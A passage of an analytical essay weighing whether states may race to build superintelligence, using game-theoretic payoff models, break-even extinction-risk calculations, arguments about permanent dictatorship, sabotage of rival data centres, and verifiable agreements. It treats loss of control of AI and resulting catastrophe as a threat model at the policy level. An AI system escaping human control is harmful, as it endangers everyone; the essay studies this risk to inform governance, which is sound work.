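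They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is true only of strict dominance. With the revised payoffs, a state does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, and better by racing if its rival races. A cautious government that considered only these payoffs would still race. Their conclusion therefore depends on two further claims: that a state's restraint makes its rival less likely to race, and that cooperation brings additional gains, such as joint safety rules that inspectors can verify. Both claims are plausible if China isn't yet committed to racing.

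They also set aside the possibility that human extinction is much worse for a state than domination by a rival, which would strengthen their argument. If a race between the two states were so dangerous that its payoff fell below zero, a state should hold back even if its rival raced.

Roussel and colleagues include that possibility in their model. They set the value of a safe victory at 1 and call the cost of a catastrophe *C*. In the version where the winner takes everything, a state that loses safely gets 0. If two equally capable states both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. On one of their settings, a state that races against a paused rival raises its chance to about 82 per cent, but has a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins. Their formulas then give two important values of *C*:

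- If *C* is below about 1.6, each state prefers to race even if the other pauses. They call this world Preemption.
- If *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state will pause if it trusts the other to pause, and race if it doesn't. They call this Trust.
- If *C* is above about 8.9, each state prefers to pause whatever the other does. They call this Safe Harmony.

When one state is well ahead, the leader may also pause while the laggard races to catch up. A pause is easier to sustain when the prize for winning is smaller. Greater uncertainty about how to build superintelligence also helps, because a state that sprints is then less sure of building it first.

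In the break-even example, victory is worth 10 million citizens' lives and a catastrophe would kill all 340 million, so *C* is 34 and both states should pause even if they don't trust each other. The model yields Preemption only if victory is worth more than about 210 million lives, or over 60 per cent of the American population. Higher incomes and better medicine could hardly be worth that much, though avoiding conquest might be. *C* includes only a state's own losses, so a government that also counted foreign deaths would have a far larger *C* and even more reason to pause.

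The result is less secure than it looks, because the model assumes a fixed rate at which taking more risk makes a state faster. If a state could get the same increase in its chance of winning at a 1 per cent risk, pausing when an equally capable rival also paused would be worthwhile only if *C* were at least about 38, so states with a *C* of 34 would race. Roussel and colleagues also treat the competition as a single choice by each of two unified states, but governments can change course, and a state that loses may carry on and build a dangerous system later.

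They think governments increasingly recognise the danger, citing expert warnings, the 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park in England and the national safety institutes that followed. Since they wrote in May 2026, *Qiushi* has warned about risks to human survival and the two presidents have agreed to talk. But Trump has rejected global rules, and his administration still treats staying ahead as a form of defence.

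These arguments are strong against a government that races for wealth or prestige, since *B* is then modest and even a few percentage points of added risk outweigh its own citizens' gain. They are weaker against a government that races out of fear. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, because they consider that certainty unrealistic. But a government that believed its rival was certain to race would estimate a much larger *B* and a smaller *p*, and could conclude that it had to race for its citizens' sake.

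## Racing to stop a rival from winning

A government that races to avoid conquest has a better excuse for endangering foreigners than one that races for higher incomes. It can admit that its programme might kill people worldwide and still argue that a rival's victory would be worse. A threshold deontologist would then set aside the constraint against endangering them.

This justification holds only if the rival's victory would be bad enough and likely enough, racing would make it substantially less likely, and the government has no less harmful way of preventing it.

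### The fear of a permanent dictatorship

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He compares superintelligence to the military technology that decided the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a 20- to 30-year technological lead destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and killed between 20,000 and 50,000 Iraqis. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because billions of automated scientists would do decades of weapons research in a few years. Even nuclear weapons might not protect the losing side if better sensors could find every submarine and tiny drones could disable the missiles.

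Aschenbrenner also fears that the winner's rule might never end, and writes that "we risk it all" if America and its allies lose. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police officers, who might refuse an order or join a coup. A perfectly obedient robot army would do neither.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warns of a "global totalitarian dictatorship". He doesn't think restraint would help. If companies in democratic countries stopped, he says, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going".

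This argument doesn't rely on national partiality, so a government that counted everyone equally could make it. People in Brazil would live under the dictatorship too, and Amodei expects the Chinese people to suffer most from their own government's use of AI. The argument also avoids Walzer's doubts about whether a threat to one nation can justify killing outsiders.

### How bad and how likely the loss would be

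*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example in which racing looks rational. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. If it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it instead and then either lose control or gain a decisive advantage. A state that considers these outcomes equally bad will go ahead, because building carries the lower risk.

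The people affected may not consider the outcomes equally bad. Suppose that China would also have a 10 per cent chance of losing control, and that losing control means extinction. Holding back then carries a 2 per cent risk of extinction and an 18 per cent risk of Chinese domination. Going ahead raises the risk of extinction by eight percentage points and eliminates the risk of domination. It is worthwhile only if domination is at least 44 per cent as bad as extinction.

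More generally, let *r* be the amount by which racing reduces the risk of domination, and *p* the amount by which it adds to the risk of extinction. Let *d* be how bad domination is if everyone's death counts as 1. Racing averts at least as much harm as it threatens only if:

*r × d ≥ p.*

People disagree sharply about *d*. Compton's remark about Nazi slavery implies a low value, while the Cold War slogan "better dead than Red" implies a value above 1. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that officials who share the slogan's view could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. The paper favors keeping the risk near the three in a million that Buck attributed to Compton.

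Most people who live under dictatorships don't think they would be better off dead, which suggests that *d* is well below 1. A dictatorship that never ends is harder to judge. If people who never exist lose nothing, but a miserable life harms the person who lives it, thousands of years of oppression could be worse than extinction. That would require most lives under the regime to be worse than no life at all, and neither Aschenbrenner nor Amodei claims anything that extreme.

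The probability of a lasting dictatorship is just as uncertain. For a Chinese victory to lead to one, superintelligence has to give its first owner a decisive advantage, nuclear deterrence has to fail, China's government has to use its advantage to rule other countries, and its rule has to last. If each step has a 50 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of a lasting world dictatorship after a Chinese victory is about 6 per cent. If each has a 90 per cent chance, it is about 66 per cent. Aschenbrenner admits that he doesn't know what China's leaders intend and that they might leave other countries alone. Amodei accepts that nuclear deterrence may survive, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on it. A government that won't rely on deterrence to prevent conquest has to be equally cautious about losing control of its own systems.

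The danger is also less pressing if China is far behind. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic nevertheless puts the best American models "at least several months" ahead. It says the gap is not larger because Chinese companies exploit loopholes in export controls and train their models on the outputs of American ones. The company competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in stricter controls. But if it is right that controls could keep China one to two years behind, the United States could go more slowly and still stay ahead.

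### Whether winning would prevent it

An American victory could also end in dictatorship. Katzke and Futerman point out that whoever controlled the American system would have a decisive advantage over other Americans as well as over China, which would make a coup much easier. A race increases that risk because the government would have to build the system quickly and in secret. Amodei shares the concern. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors most likely to abuse AI, but he also includes democracies and AI companies. He would forbid democratic governments from using AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home.

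The benefit of racing therefore depends on how much more dangerous a Chinese victory would be than an American one. Suppose that racing shifts 40 percentage points of the chance of winning from China to the United States. If a Chinese victory had a 60 per cent chance of leading to a lasting world dictatorship and an American victory had a 10 per cent chance, racing would reduce the risk of dictatorship by 20 points. If the American figure were 40 per cent, the reduction would be only 8 points.

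Racing might also provoke China to attack American data centres before it loses the race. Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States might avoid an attack. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing. The American project might stay secret, though that is unlikely because it needs enormous data centres. Or China might expect to win, in which case the race is close and neither side has time to be careful. Better security doesn't solve the problem, since China can keep up if it can steal American research and has more reason to attack if it can't.

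They add that a decisive advantage would probably require a sudden leap in capability, because other countries could keep pace with gradual progress. A sudden leap would also leave very little time to work out how to control the new system. Aschenbrenner accepts much of this. He thinks a country with a two-month lead would have no margin for safety, and that a narrow win would probably be a "pyrrhic victory".

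These dangers make *r* smaller and *p* larger, but they don't prove that a country should hold back alone. In Katzke and Futerman's own example, the United States goes ahead. Their argument is more convincing as a reason for both countries to stop together.

### "They will build it anyway"

At the January 2026 World Economic Forum in Davos, an interviewer suggested to Amodei that he could just slow down. He replied that "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology "at a similar pace", and that an enforceable agreement to slow down would be very hard to get. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that a somewhat slower pace might be good but would require coordination. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* reports that Hassabis said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined.

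Their reply is partly right. If the risk of extinction is 8 per cent when only China races and 10 per cent when both countries do, American racing adds 2 points, not 10. But 2 points still means 160 million expected deaths, and it is far above the break-even limit of 0.12 per cent for a race that would bring only medical benefits. Racing would have to prevent something on the scale of a world dictatorship to justify that risk.

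The figure of 2 points also assumes that China will race whatever the United States does. Suppose the risk is 1 per cent if neither country races. If China would hold back when the United States did, an American decision to race would raise the risk from 1 to 10 per cent, adding 9 points. Let *s* be the probability that China races even if the United States holds back, and assume that it certainly races if the United States does. The added risk, in percentage points, is:

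*10 − [8s + (1 − s)] = 9 − 7s.*

A lower *s* also weakens the reason for racing, since a country that isn't racing is much less likely to dominate the others. If racing reduces the risk of dictatorship by 20 percentage points when China is certain to race, the average reduction is 20*s* points. The table shows how bad a dictatorship would have to be for racing to break even.

| Chance that China races anyway | Added risk of extinction (points) | Reduction in risk of dictatorship (points) | Break-even badness of dictatorship (everyone's death = 1) |
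|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 75% | 3.75 | 15 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 10 | 0.55 |
| 25% | 7.25 | 5 | 1.45 |
| 0% | 9 | 0 | No value is high enough |

These numbers are invented, but they show how much the argument depends on what China would do. If China is certain to race, racing is justified even if a dictatorship would be only a tenth as bad as extinction. If there is a one in four chance that China would race anyway, racing is justified only if a dictatorship would be worse than extinction. The table overstates the case for racing, because it ignores the chance that an unopposed American programme would itself lead to dictatorship.

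Aschenbrenner's forecast suggests that *s* was below 100 per cent when he wrote. He discussed what would happen "if and when" China's leaders woke up to AGI, and he expected rapid progress in AI to make them do so. A government that follows his advice may therefore help create the competitor it fears.

A deontologist has another reason to distrust the 2-point figure, which comes from subtracting the deaths a country prevents from the deaths it causes. Suppose each programme accounts for half of the 10 per cent risk when both countries race. The United States then causes a 5 per cent risk and reduces the risk from China's programme from 8 to 5 per cent, perhaps because China is less likely to finish first. A consequentialist subtracts 3 from 5 and gets 2. But if the United States gives ten times the usual weight to deaths its own programme causes, the result is 50 − 3, or 47 points. If *r*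 is 20 points, a dictatorship would then have to be more than twice as bad as extinction to justify racing.

Someone who thinks a dictatorship would be half as bad as extinction could approve of racing only if she gave the deaths her country causes at most 2.6 times the usual weight. That is a very low limit for a deontologist who wouldn't kill one person to save five.

### Why both sides might race at a loss

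Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, describes how two rational governments could race even though each expects to lose by it. The winner gets a prize worth *V* if its AI is safe, which has probability *π*. If the AI is unsafe, both countries suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them *D*. Building the AI costs *I*. In the version where the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

*Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I*

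*Follower: −(1 − π)D.*

Suppose that *V* is 100, *π* is 0.8, *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 10. The leader expects 80 − 200 − 10, a loss of 130, while the follower expects a loss of 200. Each government would therefore rather lead than follow, though both would be better off if nobody built the AI. Doubling *D* raises the leader's expected loss to 330 and the follower's to 400, so leading is still better by 70. The range of cases in which governments race despite an expected loss is what Tan calls the "suicide region". He concludes that even a serious AI accident wouldn't slow the race, because both governments would raise their estimate of *D* by the same amount.

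Governments have a stronger incentive to race if each believes it is the more careful of the two, although they can't both be right. Suppose each thinks its own AI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. The expected loss from following is then 300, and the advantage of leading rises from 70 to 170. Tan calls the extra 100 a "saviour premium". It grows with *D*, so the governments that fear a catastrophe most have the strongest incentive to race.

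Tan's result depends on the strong assumption that the follower faces exactly the same risk as the leader, so a country's decision to race adds no risk and *D* drops out of the comparison. If racing adds even a little risk, *D* matters again. Suppose that leading carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe and following an 18 per cent risk. Leading is then better only if *D* is below 3,500. If *D* is 5,000, the leader expects to lose 930 and the follower 900, so a rational government would rather follow. In the model, someone is also certain to win, but a government that believes its rival might wait has a further reason to wait.

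The suicide region could explain a real race, but it wouldn't justify one, because the model leaves out the losses of countries that aren't racing.

Some of Tan's remedies change the payoffs. If the winner had to give its rival half the prize, each country would expect 40 from a safe AI whoever built it, and neither would want to bear the cost of going first. Tan also suggests making the leader liable for a catastrophe. In the example, a penalty of 350 would be enough to cancel the advantage of leading. But nobody could collect it after an extinction, so liability would be more useful against smaller disasters.

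### Slowing or disabling the rival

A government can't claim that it has to race if it can stop a rival from winning in another way. The least drastic option is to withhold the advanced chips that the rival needs. Amodei thinks export controls could slow autocracies down for a few years, which would give democracies time to build AI more carefully. Aschenbrenner suggests that democracies could use such a lead to delay their own development by six months at a critical moment.

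If that is the purpose of the lead, a government has to use it. A government that is 18 months ahead and never slows down endangers everyone more than it needs to. Controls also have a drawback, because they may convince China that the United States intends to dominate it.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence instead. A state that saw its rival trying to gain dominance would sabotage the project, first through espionage and covert interference, then through open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres. If every government expected this, none would make the attempt. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the leading powers' situation.

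A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that deterrence can't stop the race because the risk of extinction no longer deters anyone when both sides face it whoever wins. Tan reasons the same way, but this reasoning doesn't apply to sabotage. A wrecked data centre is a loss only to the country that built it, so the threat of sabotage still affects a country's choice between leading and following.

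Sabotage also has a moral advantage over racing, since it targets the project that creates the danger rather than bystanders in other countries. The main objection is that it could start a war. If a war would kill 500 million people, sabotage would have to carry a 32 per cent risk of war before its expected death toll matched the 160 million from adding 2 percentage points to the risk of extinction. However, sabotage might only delay the rival, and each repeated attack would bring a new risk of war.

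Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare sabotage with other strategies. They rate mutual sabotage as a high risk for war and a medium risk for loss of control, an American national project as a high risk for both, and an internationally coordinated halt as a low risk for both. These ratings are their own judgments, and both are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt. They note that sabotage works only while governments can see and reach each other's projects, and that governments may lose this ability if training AI comes to need fewer chips.

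### Agreements to hold back

Katzke and Futerman believe the United States and China face a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does. In their illustration, each gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *t* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10*t* on average and racing is worth 1 + *t*, so a country should hold back if *t* is above 1/9. They conclude that an agreement could work even if inspectors sometimes missed a violation.

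With payoffs closer to what Aschenbrenner fears, a country would need far more trust. Suppose racing alone is worth 9 and holding back while the rival races is worth −10. A country should then hold back only if *t* is above about 92 per cent. An agreement is still possible, but each side would need strong evidence that the other was complying.

Some of that evidence would be fairly easy to get. Satellites can detect the huge data centres that a superintelligence project would need, and Katzke and Futerman suggest also using whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on chips. Inspections often fail because they expose other military secrets, but a superintelligence project should be easier to tell apart from ordinary AI work than most weapons programmes are from civilian industry. Katzke and Futerman accept that this could change if developers learned to spread training across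 many sites.

Aschenbrenner considers a treaty "fanciful". Cold War agreements left each side with thousands of nuclear weapons, so a country that cheated couldn't gain much. But if a lead of a few months in AI is decisive, a secret crash programme could win everything. This is a serious objection to an agreement reached when both countries are close to superintelligence, but a weaker one to an earlier agreement, when cheating would take years to pay off. Tan similarly expects monitoring to calm the race in its early stages but to risk a last-minute sprint near the end. A government that refuses to negotiate early therefore can't excuse itself later by saying it's too late for a treaty.

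Current efforts fall well short of such an agreement. The White House Accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments under which six American companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). The accord could make American AI safer at any given pace of development, but it doesn't bind China or require anyone to slow down.

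Britain has proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would pursue it during its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China. A promise of human oversight wouldn't stop a race, although independent checks could build some of the trust that a stricter agreement would need. Nobody has agreed to the compact yet, so a government couldn't rely on it today as an alternative to racing.

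Governments can also create alternatives to racing. Barnett and Scher want countries to build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to halt dangerous AI development, even if they don't intend to use it soon. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that some of the people building AI have also signed a statement asking the US government to help develop tools for slowing it down if that becomes necessary. A government that turns down such requests is partly responsible if it later has no choice but to race.

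### When both states claim the emergency

Chinese officials may see the American programme as the threat. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's 2024 call for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and think that such statements give China and Russia clear reason to worry about their security. Hendrycks and colleagues expect any superpower to treat a rival's vastly more powerful AI as a national emergency. If it is permissible for one country to endanger the world to avoid defeat, it seems permissible for the other as well. Two governments, each acting permissibly, would then expose people in Brazil to a 10 per cent risk of death.

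Amodei could answer that the two victories wouldn't be equally bad, because China's government is autocratic and already uses AI for repression. That is a good reason for an impartial observer to prefer an American victory, but it doesn't help third parties much, since Chinese officials will act on their own estimates. It also doesn't make a Chinese citizen's fear of foreign domination unreasonable.

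A more promising answer is that each country partly creates its own emergency, as the United States did in 1945 by planning to invade Japan. A government can't count the full danger from a rival if its own programme makes the rival race. Two countries racing out of fear would both be safer if they stopped, and each can offer to stop on condition that the other does too and that inspectors can check. A government that hasn't made this offer can't claim to have run out of alternatives.

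The rival may refuse because it wants to win or because it doesn't trust the inspections. Even then, a country can avoid being dominated by staying strong enough to defend itself, without seeking to dominate others. Amodei doubts that such a balance of power would last, because each generation of AI helps to build the next and a small lead could become impossible to close. He also points out that a balance would leave autocracies free to repress their own people. That repression would be terrible, but racing is a poor way to rescue people it might kill. His worry about a runaway lead is harder to answer, and it could justify some racing if every serious offer had failed.

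Even that permission would have to end, as Walzer thought Britain's permission to bomb German cities did in 1942. Anthropic rejects the idea that the race has a finish line and expects an "ongoing contest" between democracies and authoritarian governments. If the contest is ongoing, an emergency permission with no stated limit would be a permanent right to endanger everyone else. A government that appeals to an emergency therefore has to name the conditions under which it would slow down, such as a verified limit on its rival's largest data centres.
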